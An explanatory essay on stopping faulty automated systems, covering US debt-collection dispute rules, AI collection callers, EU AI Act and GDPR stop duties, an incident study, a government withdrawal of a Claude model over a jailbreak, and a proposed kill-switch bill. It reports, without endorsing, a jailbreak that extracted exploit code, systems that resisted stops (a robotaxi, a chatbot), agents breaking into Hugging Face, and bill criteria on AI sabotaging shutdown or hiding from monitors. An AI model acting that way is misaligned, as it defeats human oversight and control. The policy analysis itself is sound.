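The Robodebt inquiry recommended that Australia stop recovering a debt while someone disputes it. In the United States, the Fair Debt Collection Practices Act has applied a similar rule to private collection agencies since 1978. A debtor can halt collection of her account by sending a letter, and she doesn't have to prove that the agency is wrong. Other federal laws let her stop automated calls and texts, and filing for bankruptcy stops almost all collection.

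An agency has to obey these stops for each account, whether people or AI agents do the collecting. US banking professionals rank collections as the area where AI is most likely to harm customers. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) set out the details of the Act in Regulation F. The rules below were in force on 18 August 2026, according to *Communications in connection with debt collection* in the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations.

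| Trigger | Who must obey | What halts | What may continue | What ends the stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written refusal to pay or request to stop contact | Outside collectors | Communication about that debt, apart from a few notices | Lawsuits, interest, credit reporting, accepting payments | Nothing automatic, though the debtor can agree to new contact |
| Written dispute within about five weeks of the first notice | Outside collectors | Collection of the disputed amount | Interest, accepting voluntary payments | The collector sends verification or a court judgment |
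| A phone conversation, or seven calls in seven days | Outside collectors | Further calls about that debt | Texts, letters, lawsuits, interest, payments, credit reporting | Enough days pass |
| Request not to use a medium, such as texts | Outside collectors | Messages through that medium | Everything else | The debtor agrees to its use again |
| Withdrawal of consent to automated calls and texts | Anyone who sends them, including lenders | Automated messages, sometimes of one category only | Calls that a person dials and makes, letters, lawsuits, interest, payments, credit reporting | The debtor consents again |
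| Bankruptcy petition | Nearly all lenders and collectors | Almost all collection, including lawsuits | Accurate credit reporting, claims within the bankruptcy case | The case ends, or the court lifts the stop |

"Outside collectors" are mostly agencies that collect for others and companies whose main business is debt collection. The Act generally exempts a lender that collects its own loans in its own name, although California and some other states apply many of the same rules to lenders. The Act can therefore cover an AI agent when an agency runs it but not when a lender runs the same agent. If a borrower writes to her bank to dispute the balance of a car loan, the Act does not prevent the bank's AI agent from calling her that afternoon.

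### Asking for silence and disputing the debt

After a debtor asks a collection agency in writing to stop contacting her, the agency may tell her only that it is ending its collection efforts, that it or the lender may use a remedy they ordinarily use, or that one of them intends to use a particular remedy. A lawsuit is such a remedy, and in *Heintz v. Jenkins* (1995) the Supreme Court indicated that the request doesn't prevent one. The request may make a lawsuit more likely, because the agency can no longer use cheaper ways of reaching her. It generally binds only the agency that received it, so she may have to write again if another agency takes over.

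A debtor can stop collection itself, not only contact, by disputing the debt in time. The agency must send her a notice that itemises the debt, including interest, fees and payments. If she disputes the debt in writing within 30 days of receiving the notice, the agency must stop collecting the disputed amount until it sends her verification of the debt or a copy of a judgment. The agency may assume that the notice took five working days to arrive. An e-mail or web form counts as writing if the agency accepts messages that way.

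If the debtor disputes the debt only by phone, the agency can keep collecting, but it may no longer assume that the debt is valid. Whether she disputes it by phone or in writing, the agency must say that the debt is disputed if it gives a credit bureau information about it. During a written dispute, the agency should also hold back any new report to a credit bureau, because Federal Trade Commission staff have treated credit reporting as a form of collection.

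The Act sets no deadline for sending verification. An agency that never replies is not allowed to collect, but interest can keep accruing if the loan contract allows it. The agency can also return the account to the lender, whom the dispute doesn't bind.

If a debtor sends the same dispute again, the agency can reply that it has already answered and doesn't have to verify the debt a second time. It does have to verify the debt again if the debtor sends new evidence. The CFPB gives the example of a debtor who receives verification and then sends a cancelled check showing that she paid. An agent that handles disputes therefore has to read the attachments, because a program that compared only the wording of the letters would dismiss the second as a repeat.

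### Limiting calls and automated messages

Under Regulation F, an agency is presumed to break the ban on harassing calls if it calls about a debt more than seven times in seven days, or within seven days after speaking to the debtor about it by phone. A debtor who discusses a debt on a Monday call therefore gets a pause in calls about it until the following Monday, without asking for one. The limit applies to each debt separately, so an agency collecting three debts from the same person could call 21 times in a week. Texts and e-mails don't count towards it.

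The Telephone Consumer Protection Act applies to any person who makes automated calls or sends automated texts (Federal Communications Commission [FCC], 2026), so lenders have to follow it too. It covers AI voice agents because it applies to artificial voices. Its coverage of texts is less certain because, since the Supreme Court's 2021 decision in *Facebook v. Duguid*, much software that texts a chosen list of customers has fallen outside the Act's definition of an automatic dialler.

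From 25 November 2026, FCC rules let a company treat a reply of "stop" to a payment reminder as covering payment reminders only, so fraud alerts can continue, according to National Law Review's *FCC Adopts Overhaul of TCPA Consent Revocation Rules* (2026). The company may also name one way of opting out, such as replying to the text, and ignore requests that arrive any other way. It has up to ten business days to act on an opt-out, though the FCC is considering a shorter period. A broader rule, under which one opt-out would have ended all automated messages from a company, never took effect.

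An outside collector shouldn't rely on those ten days, because Regulation F separately forbids it to use a medium once someone has asked it not to, and allows no such delay. The regulation doesn't prescribe how the person must ask. National Law Review's *FCC Narrows the TCPA “Revoke All” Rule, Permits Exclusive Opt-Out Methods* (2026) reports that the FCC also refused to let debt collectors substitute other agencies' opt-out methods for its own. If a debtor tells the voice agent "no more texts", the collector should stop texting her at once, even if its messages list replying "stop" as the only way to opt out.

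### Bankruptcy and the UK's Breathing Space

When a debtor files for bankruptcy, a stop called the automatic stay takes effect immediately. No judge has to order it, and it applies before most creditors have heard of the case. It halts calls, letters, lawsuits and wage deductions, whoever is collecting, with exceptions for matters such as criminal proceedings and some child support. An unsecured lender generally can't claim interest for the period after the filing. If a program withdraws a payment from the debtor's account after the filing, the withdrawal violates the stay even if the creditor hasn't yet received notice, although the debtor can claim damages only for a wilful violation. An agency that uses such programs should check new court filings every day. It should also ask a lawyer before accepting even a voluntary payment, because whether it can do so depends on the type of bankruptcy.

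The stay usually lasts until the court closes or dismisses the case or grants a discharge, which permanently bars creditors from collecting most of the debtor's old debts. A creditor can ask the court to lift the stay sooner. A debtor whose previous case was dismissed within the past year may get a stay of only 30 days. Bankruptcy also has lasting drawbacks for the debtor, so it is a poor remedy for one faulty demand.

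The UK's milder version, Breathing Space, began in England and Wales in May 2021. It gives a person in debt 60 days in which original lenders and collection agencies must stop most interest, fees and enforcement on qualifying debts and may not press her for payment. She should keep paying rent and other current bills, and creditors may accept payments towards the old debts. A separate version for people receiving treatment in a mental health crisis lasts as long as the treatment, plus 30 days.

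Suppose a debtor owes $1,800 at 24% interest. If her dispute in the United States takes 60 days to resolve, the balance can grow by $71. A freeze like Britain's Breathing Space would keep it at $1,800. One Breathing Space application can also cover debts to several lenders, while the US debtor has to write to each agency. But a debt adviser must first confirm that an applicant qualifies, and she can normally use the standard scheme only once in 12 months. The US dispute is better suited to an error by one collector, because the debtor can start it herself on the day she notices the error.

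### A dispute at 10:00 and a text message at 10:05

Suppose an agency uses four programs to collect that $1,800. One sends texts, one makes voice calls, one arranges payment plans and one prepares lawsuits. At 10:00, well before her deadline, the debtor fills in the dispute form on the agency's website and ticks "The amount is wrong". The text program has a reminder queued for 10:05.

| Program | What it had planned | What it does after the dispute | What it may still do |
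|---|---|---|---|
| Text messages | A reminder at 10:05 | Cancels this reminder and all later ones | Confirm receipt of the dispute without asking for money |
| Voice calls | A call at 11:30 | Cancels the call | Answer if she calls with a question |
| Payment plans | A new offer at noon and a $150 withdrawal at midnight | Withholds the offer and suspends the withdrawal | Accept a payment she chooses to make |
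| Court filings | A lawsuit on Friday | Holds the lawsuit | Keep track of the deadline for suing |

If a debtor owes the agency several debts and makes a single payment, the payment program must not apply any of it to the disputed debt. While the court program is paused, the time limit for suing usually keeps running. If 20 days remain, someone should ask the lender for verification the morning the dispute arrives.

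An agency could give each of its four programs its own switch and have the web form set all four. If each switch failed in 1% of disputes, independently of the others, at least one program would keep collecting in about 394 out of 10,000 disputes a year. If all the programs instead read one shared account status, and the form failed to set it in 1% of disputes, collection would continue in 100.

Each of those 100 failures would be worse, because all four programs would keep running, but it would also be easier to find. Every evening an employee could compare the number of disputes received with the number of accounts newly on hold. With separate switches, the employee would have to make four comparisons and know about every program, including any that another department had recently added.

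The text program should check the status immediately before sending, and send nothing if it can't read the status. If it checks only when it builds its queue at 9:00, the reminder will still go out at 10:05. The agency can't recall a text already on its way through the phone network. The Act excuses an unintentional violation if the agency had reasonable procedures to prevent it, and a check just before sending would be much easier to defend than four switches that someone sets by hand.

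A shared status should list each restriction separately, with what it blocks and what ends it, because the legal stops differ in scope and duration. A program should act only when no listed restriction blocks the action. Suppose the debtor had also asked for no more texts a month earlier. If the status were a single on/off marker, the texts would start again when the agency verified the debt and changed her account from "off" to "on". With separate entries, verification would lift the dispute restriction and leave the ban on texts in place. If she had disputed only $600 in fees, the dispute entry would also need that amount, because the agency may keep collecting the other $1,200.

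### What happened when people took over from AI callers

An agency that switches off a faulty voice agent has to decide whether people should make the calls instead. *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses data from April 2021 to December 2023 from a Chinese online lender that had both AI and human callers. The AI callers spoke in an obviously synthetic voice and gave scripted answers to seven types of reply. The researchers measured how much of the overdue amount each group of borrowers repaid, counting later payments as worth slightly less.

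The first comparison used the lender's cutoff of 300 yuan (about $42) in outstanding principal. AI callers kept nearly all debts up to that amount, while people took over larger ones by the sixth day after the due date. Borrowers just above and just below the cutoff were otherwise similar. After a month, AI callers had collected 9 percentage points less of the overdue amount than human callers, and after a year the gap was still about 5 points.

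For larger debts, the lender ran a randomised experiment with some borrowers who were late for the second time. Human callers handled half the cases from the start. AI callers handled the other half from day 2 to day 5, and then people took over. By day 5 the AI group had repaid 12 points less. Five days after people took over, the gap was 2 points, and by day 30 it was 0.8 points.

The remaining gap hardly changed over the next 11 months, and borrowers whom the AI had called first were 1 to 2 percentage points more likely to miss each of their next 12 monthly payments. Weekend calls and inexperienced human callers also collected less at first, but those losses disappeared within days. Choi and colleagues suspect that contact from an AI does particular damage. They call the evidence only suggestive, because even the weakest human callers they tested did much better than the AI.

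The difference may be partly because promises to a machine feel less binding. On the first day of calls, borrowers who answered an AI were 21 percentage points less likely to promise payment than those who answered a person. Those who did promise the AI they would pay were also less likely to keep their word.

These results suggest that replacing AI callers with people would not lower a lender's repayments. The main cost of the switch is labour. Answered calls averaged about 47 seconds with a person and 28 with the AI. If 10,000 debtors each answered one call a day, human callers would spend about 130 hours a day talking, which is five hours each for 26 people. The researchers found that, after subtracting callers' pay, AI was roughly as profitable as people on small debts but still slightly less profitable on larger ones.

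Human callers collected more than the AI, but this doesn't show that they treated debtors better. Until April 2022, they phoned borrowers' "emergency contacts", typically parents and colleagues, much more often than the AI did in the first few days. When the lender banned these early calls, the human lead in repayments through day 4 fell from 13.3 to 9.4 points. Some of that lead evidently came from a form of pressure that Regulation F largely forbids to outside collectors. The AI's call frequency would also be a problem in the United States. After a year, it was still calling borrowers who hadn't paid almost twice a day, which is about twice the number of weekly calls that Regulation F presumes acceptable.

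The lender left no group without calls, so the experiments can't show what a complete pause would cost. An agency that has found a fault could stop outgoing calls for a week and have its few available employees answer incoming ones. The debtors who need this fallback are those who call to pay, dispute a debt or ask for more time. For everyone else, the agency should waive interest and late fees during the pause.

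Newer AI agents may persuade debtors better than the scripted callers did, but the evidence comes from simulations. *Debt Collection Negotiations with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a system tested with synthetic debt data. Its developers say it needs stricter validation before anyone uses it on real debtors. *Everyone is unique* (2026) simulates debtors with different temperaments. Its "emotional confrontation" category covers people who consider the collection unreasonable and question it or respond angrily. A real debtor who reacts that way may be right about the debt, so a collector's agent should first check whether she is disputing it.

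### Counting disputes to find a wider fault

Each of these stops protects one account. If a software update adds a wrong fee to 500 debts and 25 people dispute it, the agency must stop collecting from those 25 but may continue with the other 475, even though under Regulation F their failure to dispute isn't an admission that the debts are valid.

Verification may not reveal the fault, because some courts accept a written confirmation that the agency is demanding what the lender says it is owed. If the lender's records contain the wrong fee, the agency will confirm it and resume collection after each of the 25 disputes. Similarly, Australia's tribunal kept setting aside individual debts while Robodebt produced more. Someone has to count the disputes and have the authority to stop collection for the whole group.

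Regulation F makes disputes easier to count by requiring the agency's notice to include boxes the debtor can tick, such as "This is not my debt" and "The amount is wrong". The agency should also count oral denials. When a borrower told the Chinese lender's AI callers that she owed nothing, they asked her to recall her borrowing history. They referred complaints they couldn't classify to customer service. If nobody collects these denials, a hundred people could tell the voice agent that they have already paid without any manager learning of it.

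Suppose the agency sends 20,000 notices a month in 40 batches of 500, and 1% of recipients normally tick "The amount is wrong". That makes 200 disputes a month, or five per batch. If the wrong fee raises the number in one batch from five to 25, the monthly total rises only to 220. That could easily happen by chance, since the total normally varies by about 14 either way, but a fivefold increase in one batch is hard to miss. The agency should therefore count disputes by batch, by lender and by software version.

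An automatic rule could hold a whole batch once 15 people have disputed the amount. With 40 batches a month, it would cause a false stop about once in ten years and catch an incorrect fee about 99% of the time. But disputes arrive over roughly five weeks, so the fifteenth would come after about three weeks. A threshold of ten would stop the batch about a week earlier but cause slightly more than one false stop a month.

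The lower threshold is better here because a false stop costs so little. If each of the 500 people owes $1,800 at 24% interest, waiving a day's interest for the whole batch costs about $600. An employee can use that day to check 20 of the accounts against the original loan contracts and payment records, and release the batch if they match. She shouldn't rely only on the file the lender sent to the agency, because it may contain the error.

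If they don't agree, the hold has to cover all 500 accounts in all four programs, including those of people who never replied. The agency should also warn the lender the same day, because other agencies may be collecting from the same faulty records. It then sends everyone a corrected notice and refunds those who have paid the fee. People whose pay depends on the amount collected, such as the Chinese lender's human callers, should not decide when collection resumes.

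## Stops imposed from outside: European law, suppliers and governments

A debtor can halt collection of her own account, but when a fault affects hundreds of accounts, the agency usually decides whether to stop collecting on all of them. Robodebt showed that organisations don't always want to stop, though regulators, AI suppliers and governments can sometimes force them to. The EU's AI Act divides that power among several parties, and in June 2026 an order from the US government led Anthropic to withdraw an AI model from every business that used it.

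### Which business uses European law covers

The stopping duties in the AI Act, a 2024 EU regulation, apply to "high-risk" systems, and the Act lists the uses that count as high-risk. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives individuals a separate right to human intervention in some automated decisions.

| Use | High-risk under the AI Act? | Human intervention under the GDPR? |
|---|---|---|
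| Scoring individuals' creditworthiness | Yes, except to detect fraud | Usually, if the decision is fully automated |
| Screening and ranking job applicants | Yes | Usually, if the decision is fully automated |
| Granting, reducing or reclaiming public benefits | Yes, for public authorities and those acting for them | Depends on the law that authorises the decision |
| Private debt collection | Not listed | Only for decisions that seriously affect a person |
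| Contracts between businesses | Not listed | Generally no, because the right belongs to individuals |

A collection agency's system could still be high-risk if it scores debtors' creditworthiness, but one that only sends reminders and arranges payment plans probably isn't. The furniture maker's purchasing agent and systems that score companies instead of people also fall outside the list.

The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment postponed them. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The first date applies to credit, hiring and benefits, and the second to AI built into regulated products such as lifts.

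### Who must stop a high-risk system

Suppose a German bank buys a credit-scoring system, and an update makes it score applicants from one ethnic group too low. Under the AI Act, the supplier is the provider and the bank is the deployer.

Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that the people overseeing it can disregard, override or reverse a result, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. They must also be able to interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state". A loan officer could therefore approve one applicant despite her low score, or stop the scoring altogether.

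The Act doesn't define a safe state. A factory robot might be in one when its arm stops moving, but what counts as safe for a scoring system depends on the software around it. If the bank's loan software treats a missing score as zero, it would refuse every new applicant once scoring stopped. In a safe state, unscored applications would go to an underwriter, and any refusals still in the mail queue would stay there. The bank has to arrange much of this itself, because the provider may not know how the bank's other software handles a missing score.

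Article 26 requires the bank to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An employee who needs a director's permission to stop the scoring arguably lacks that authority. Under Article 14, overseers should also stay aware that people tend to rely too much on AI, although the experiments with recruiters and bankers suggest that awareness may not be enough.

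The bank must also monitor the system. If it has reason to consider that using the system as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authority without undue delay. Discrimination against an ethnic group would be such a risk. In *The Law of Stop*, the law professor Oren Perez (2026) points out that this rule has a weakness, because the provider writes the instructions and the Act gives the deployer no independent way to find risks that remain when it follows the instructions.

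Article 26 requires the bank to suspend "the use of that system". The bank might prefer to keep the system's approvals and send only its proposed refusals to underwriters, but the Act, read literally, requires it to stop using the system for both. A bank that wants the narrower stop should discuss it beforehand with the authority, which for lending is normally its financial supervisor.

Article 20 separately requires a provider that has reason to consider that its system breaches the Act to immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate, and to inform deployers. The provider can therefore impose a stop on a bank as well as obstruct one, because disabling the system would end the scoring at every bank that uses it, even one with no applicants from the affected group.

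Under Article 73, the provider must report a serious incident to the authority, generally within 15 days of learning of it. The limit is 10 days if someone has died and 2 days for the most serious disruptions of critical infrastructure. Serious incidents include breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, so unlawful discrimination in lending could qualify.

Article 79 lets the authority investigate a system that may present a risk. If it finds a breach, it must require the provider or deployer to correct, withdraw or recall the system within 15 working days at most. If the company doesn't act adequately, the authority can prohibit or restrict the system. A lender that refuses 700 applicants a day, including weekends, would refuse 14,700 in those three weeks unless the lender stopped voluntarily or the authority set a shorter deadline.

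According to Perez, no authority can order an overseer to use the Article 14 stop button. An authority's power covers a running system only because the Act's definition of a recall includes disabling the system's use. He also observes that the Act specifies who must inform whom but not the order in which they should act, and that it does not require anyone to confirm that the system has stopped. It also doesn't specify who may allow the system to resume, or on what evidence.

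A company that puts its own name on a system can take on the duty to stop it without having the ability to do so. If the bank sells the scoring system to smaller lenders under its own name, it becomes the provider, even if the original supplier still runs the software. That supplier must cooperate with the bank on meeting the Act's requirements, but the Act doesn't specifically require it to help with a stop. The bank needs a contract that requires this help, as it would for any lending agent that another company runs.

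### Asking for a human decision under the GDPR

The GDPR has applied since May 2018, so individuals don't have to wait for the AI Act's new dates. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble cites the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention as examples.

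A company may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if she has explicitly consented, or if EU or national law authorises it. Where the company relies on a contract or consent, she can at least have a human intervene, give her point of view and contest the decision. Where it relies on a law, that law must provide suitable safeguards.

Having a person merely sign off the result may not be enough to avoid Article 22. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that SCHUFA, a German credit agency, itself makes an automated decision when it calculates a person's score, if a lender draws strongly on that score to decide whether to grant a loan.

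A request under Article 22 doesn't automatically suspend the decision. The applicant's refusal stands while an employee reviews her case, whereas a US debtor's written dispute halts collection in the meantime. The system also keeps running for everyone else, which Perez thinks is right for loans, because an applicant wants the bank to reconsider her case, and halting the model makes sense only when its errors are systematic.

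But individual reviews can reveal systematic errors. If employees review 20 refusals and reverse 15, the bank should find out whether the same fault affected other applicants. Once the AI Act's duties apply, such a result could also give the bank reason to suspend the system under Article 26. To notice the pattern, someone has to collect the results of the reviews.

### How often anyone stops harmful AI

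Perez, of Bar-Ilan University in Israel, argues that a stop depends on institutions as much as on a device. He describes a man who fell at the bottom of an escalator near Boston in February 2026 and whose shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked stop button, which anyone was allowed to use. He died ten days later.

Perez divides a stop into four dimensions. "Technical affordances" are what people can physically stop, where, how quickly and with what side effects. "Interruption authority" is who may order a stop, and "epistemic triggers" are the evidence that justifies one. "Epistemic standing" is whose knowledge counts. Robodebt recipients, for example, knew what they had earned, but the department gave more weight to its averages of their income.

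Perez studied how stops work in practice using the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near harms. Two AI models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently coded 1,400 incidents according to his instructions. He excluded 187 in which AI was incidental to the harm, leaving 1,213. In 972 of these, or about 80%, nothing stopped the system while it was causing harm.

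Institutions made most of the 241 stops. Companies or other private organisations made 76, government agencies 58, courts 41, and platforms or cloud providers 34. Only 32 came from a technical cutoff within the system, which is closest to what people usually mean by a kill switch.

These figures depend on Perez's definition of a stop, which excludes withdrawing a product after the harm is complete. Some of the 972 systems were therefore eventually withdrawn. The database also collects things that went wrong, and it may miss a bank that notices a faulty score and quietly holds its refusals. The 80% describes only publicly reported incidents, so a bank can't use it to estimate how often faulty systems go unstopped in general.

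Perez then asked what could have stopped the 972 systems. In 340 cases, someone had a way to stop the system but didn't use it. In the other 632, a stop was possible but none was in place. He classified 506 of those as lacking legal or institutional authority and 126 as lacking the technical means.

Authority was the missing element in 92% of the cases involving economic harm but only 20% of those involving physical harm. It was also the missing element in 87% of the cases with non-agentic systems, compared with 14% of those with agentic systems, which pursue a goal over several steps with little supervision.

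An AI agent that refuses loans causes economic harm and is also agentic, so the two patterns suggest opposite conclusions about it. The evidence on such agents is thin, since only six of the 30 agentic cases that lacked technical means involved software agents, while 23 involved vehicles or robots. A car may need better sensors to detect a hazard in time, but a bank can hold refusals in its mail queue with ordinary software. The 14% figure is therefore a poor guide to what stopping a lending agent requires.

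It can also be debatable whether a case shows missing authority or an unused stop. Perez treats COMPAS, software that US courts use to predict reoffending, as a case of missing authority. But Wisconsin's Supreme Court considered the software in 2016 and allowed judges to keep using it within limits, so arguably a court had the power to stop it and declined. He counts Robodebt as a stop by a court, but the government had already stopped raising debts based solely on averages before the court set aside the debt in *Amato*.

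Perez acknowledges further limitations. The two AI models agreed on what stopped the system in about 80% of incidents, but they agreed on whether a stop was feasible in only 60%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.32 for feasibility. Perez settled disagreements using rules he had set in advance and decided some hard cases himself. When he rechecked 24 difficult cases on which the models had agreed, he changed five.

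The finding on missing authority also depends heavily on a rule that counts deepfakes and similar content on platforms as legal gaps. Perez notes that reliable screening of such content isn't technically feasible, so another researcher might classify many of those cases as technical. Informational harms, the category that includes much of this content, account for 236 of the 506 legal gaps. If all 236 were reclassified as technical, the share of cases lacking authority would fall from 80% to 43%. Even this extreme assumption wouldn't affect the result for economic harms, where authority was missing in 128 of 139 cases.

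Only two of the 1,213 incidents involved a system that resisted being stopped. In one, a robotaxi pulled away from a police officer. In the other, a chatbot kept returning to a political topic despite attempts to correct it. But the data end in May 2026, two months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

Perez also surveyed forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found binding requirements to stop in only seven. Three of these, the EU's AI Act and laws in South Korea and Vietnam, provide for stopping a system in operation. Vietnam's law divides responsibility most clearly. Developers and providers must respond to a serious incident with measures such as suspension, and state agencies can also order a suspension. None of the forty fully explains how several parties should coordinate a stop, what records they must preserve or when the system may resume. The survey leaves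 out laws on existing activities, such as those against employment discrimination, so it doesn't cover every power to halt a faulty hiring or lending system.

### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

The best-known government stop of 2026 came from an export control directive, not from any of the AI-specific rules in Perez's survey. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It also gave a small group of cyber defenders the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, under the name Claude Mythos 5. At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on 12 June, the company received the directive, which barred all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from both models. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

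The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers, including Americans. Its other models stayed available. As with Compound's guardian in 2025, the available switch stopped more than intended.

The government gave no details of its security concern in the letter. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the company believed the reason was a "jailbreak", a way of getting round the model's safeguards. Anthropic complied but objected that a narrow jailbreak shouldn't lead to the recall of a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, provided it followed a transparent and fair process set out in law.

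Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later explained that Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. In Anthropic's tests, less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had a commercial interest in that result. The directive is unpublished, so outsiders can't compare the government's evidence with Anthropic's.

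Access returned in stages. On 26 June the government allowed a group of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again, but Fortune (2026) reported that the letter didn't mention changes for Fable 5. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on Anthropic's own services the next day, 19 days after the order. Customers who used it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft had to wait until Anthropic restored access there.

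The restart depended on a new classifier that Anthropic trained, a smaller AI system that checks requests. Anthropic says it blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extremely strong.

The new classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, and passes blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. If a company's agent writes code to retrieve customer records, the older model might therefore do some of that work after the restart. The company should test the agent on old cases before letting it act again, even though the supplier has declared the model available.

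There is no documented case of the withdrawal causing a loan, hiring, purchasing or collections process to fail. The clearest effect on another company's service was at Vercel, whose shared gateway gives software developers access to AI models. Vercel suspended Fable 5 on the gateway for all users and said it didn't know whether access would return, according to devtake's *Days after opening Fable 5 to the public, a US government order*.

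Fable 5 had been public for only three days, so few businesses had had time to depend on it. *Total Recall*, an analysis by the technology research company Forrester, said a substantial impact on business teams was unlikely because most companies hadn't yet built the model into their products and services. It warned that this might not be true of the next suspension. The episode shows how quickly a government can cut off access to a model, but it provides almost no evidence of what happens to a business that has relied on a model for a year.

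### What the AI Kill Switch Act would add

On 23 July 2026 two members of Congress, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, introduced a bill that would give the US government an express power to order such stops. The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is aimed at the largest suppliers. It would cover companies that offer an AI system to others, for example as an online service, if developing the system used more than $100 million worth of computing power and the company earns at least $500 million a year from it. A bank that uses a model only for its own loans would not be covered, but its supplier might be.

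Covered companies would have to be able to stop a model from producing output, end users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order proportionate action after determining that one of four kinds of incident had occurred outside testing:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut down.
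- It causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage through conduct that its developer or operator didn't intend.
- It conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It escapes control, which the bill defines as pursuing a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend.

The last category is very broad. One of the bill's examples is a system that changes operational rules without authorisation, so an agent that rewrote a retailer's pricing rules might qualify. Avoiding an excessive response would then depend on the requirement that action be proportionate.

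The bill is narrower than the June directive in another respect. It requires that an incident has already occurred, and findings from structured testing don't count. If the government's only evidence against Fable 5 was the Amazon researchers' test, the bill probably wouldn't have allowed the order. Congress would have to decide whether this requirement usefully protects against weak evidence or leaves a gap that forces the government to wait for harm.

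After an order, the supplier would have to preserve the model and its operating data, tell users, as far as practicable, how the order might affect them, and confirm that it had complied, which the government would then verify. The supplier could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force during the review. If the Secretary didn't decide within five days, the request would fail. The supplier could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. Disobeying an order could cost up to $20 million a day.

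The bill partly addresses the effects on businesses that depend on the model. When writing the rules on what suppliers must be able to do, the Secretary would have to consider possible disruption to critical infrastructure and graduated measures, such as slowing the system, restricting one capability or moving dependent operations to a backup or an earlier version. But the bill doesn't require advance notice to users or give them a right of appeal, and it sets no expiry date for an order or conditions for restarting the system.

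The bill had gone to a House subcommittee but had not become law when Perez published the current version of his paper on 4 October 2026. It will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends on 3 January 2027.

### When an outside stop does more harm than good

Outside authority is most useful when the organisation responsible doesn't want to stop. In the Robodebt case, an outside official with the power to suspend all averaged debts could have acted in 2017. A regulator may also notice a fault that affects several banks when each bank sees only a few odd results. Perez found that authority is usually the missing element in cases of economic harm. This supports giving someone the power to order a stop, though his data don't show which institution should hold it.

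An order to a supplier does more damage than an order to one bank because it affects all the supplier's customers at once. The lender in the earlier example receives 2,000 applications a day, and its underwriters can decide 500. If it had depended entirely on a model that was unavailable for 19 days, its queue would have reached 28,500 applications, or 57 days' work for the underwriters. With tested fixed rules to decide the clear cases, the queue would have reached 5,700, or about 11 days' work. If 50 other lenders had lost the same model, they would all have been looking for temporary underwriters, and refused or waiting applicants would have had fewer places to go.

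In *The U.S. Kill Switch Act Demands Vendor-Agnostic Agentic AI*, the technology research and advisory company Gartner predicts that agents tied to one supplier's model would fail as soon as the government ordered that model offline. It recommends building agents so that a company can redirect their work to another model. The advice is sensible, but Gartner sells such advice and is forecasting failures, not reporting ones that have happened.

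A lender has to test a replacement model on its own files before switching, because the new model may read the same tax return differently and refuse applicants whom the first would have accepted. In June, moving to another Anthropic model would have been enough, because the order named only two. If an order covered a whole company, the lender would need a model from a different supplier. Gartner also warned after the Fable 5 withdrawal that some work may have to go back to people because no weaker model can do it, and that most contracts don't provide for a government suspension.

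The right scope for an order depends on the danger. If a scoring model discriminates against one group of applicants, an authority could order lenders to hold refusals and let approved loans go ahead. Holding refusals wouldn't help if the danger is that anyone with access could use the model for cyberattacks. The government then has a reason to act against the model itself, which burdens lenders as a side effect of protecting other people.

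The amount of warning should depend on the urgency. If attackers are already using a model, even a day's delay could be harmful. If researchers have found a weakness that other available models share, as Anthropic maintains they did with Fable 5, two days' notice would add little risk and let businesses finish urgent payments and move their work. But the supplier and the government may disagree about which situation they are in, and only the government may have seen all the evidence.

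Perez proposes that emergency orders name the activity to be stopped, limit disruption to other users, state their reasons and allow prompt review. The orders would also specify the conditions for resuming and who may certify that those conditions have been met. An order would expire after a short period unless the authority showed again that it was necessary.

The government's order expires automatically, whereas a market closed under Compound v2's rule stays closed until token holders vote to reopen it. Expiry protects the many businesses that depend on a supplier but have no vote, and whose losses grow every day. But an agency that misses a deadline could let a dangerous model return. A supplier should therefore still have to show that it has repaired any fault it has confirmed, even after the order expires.
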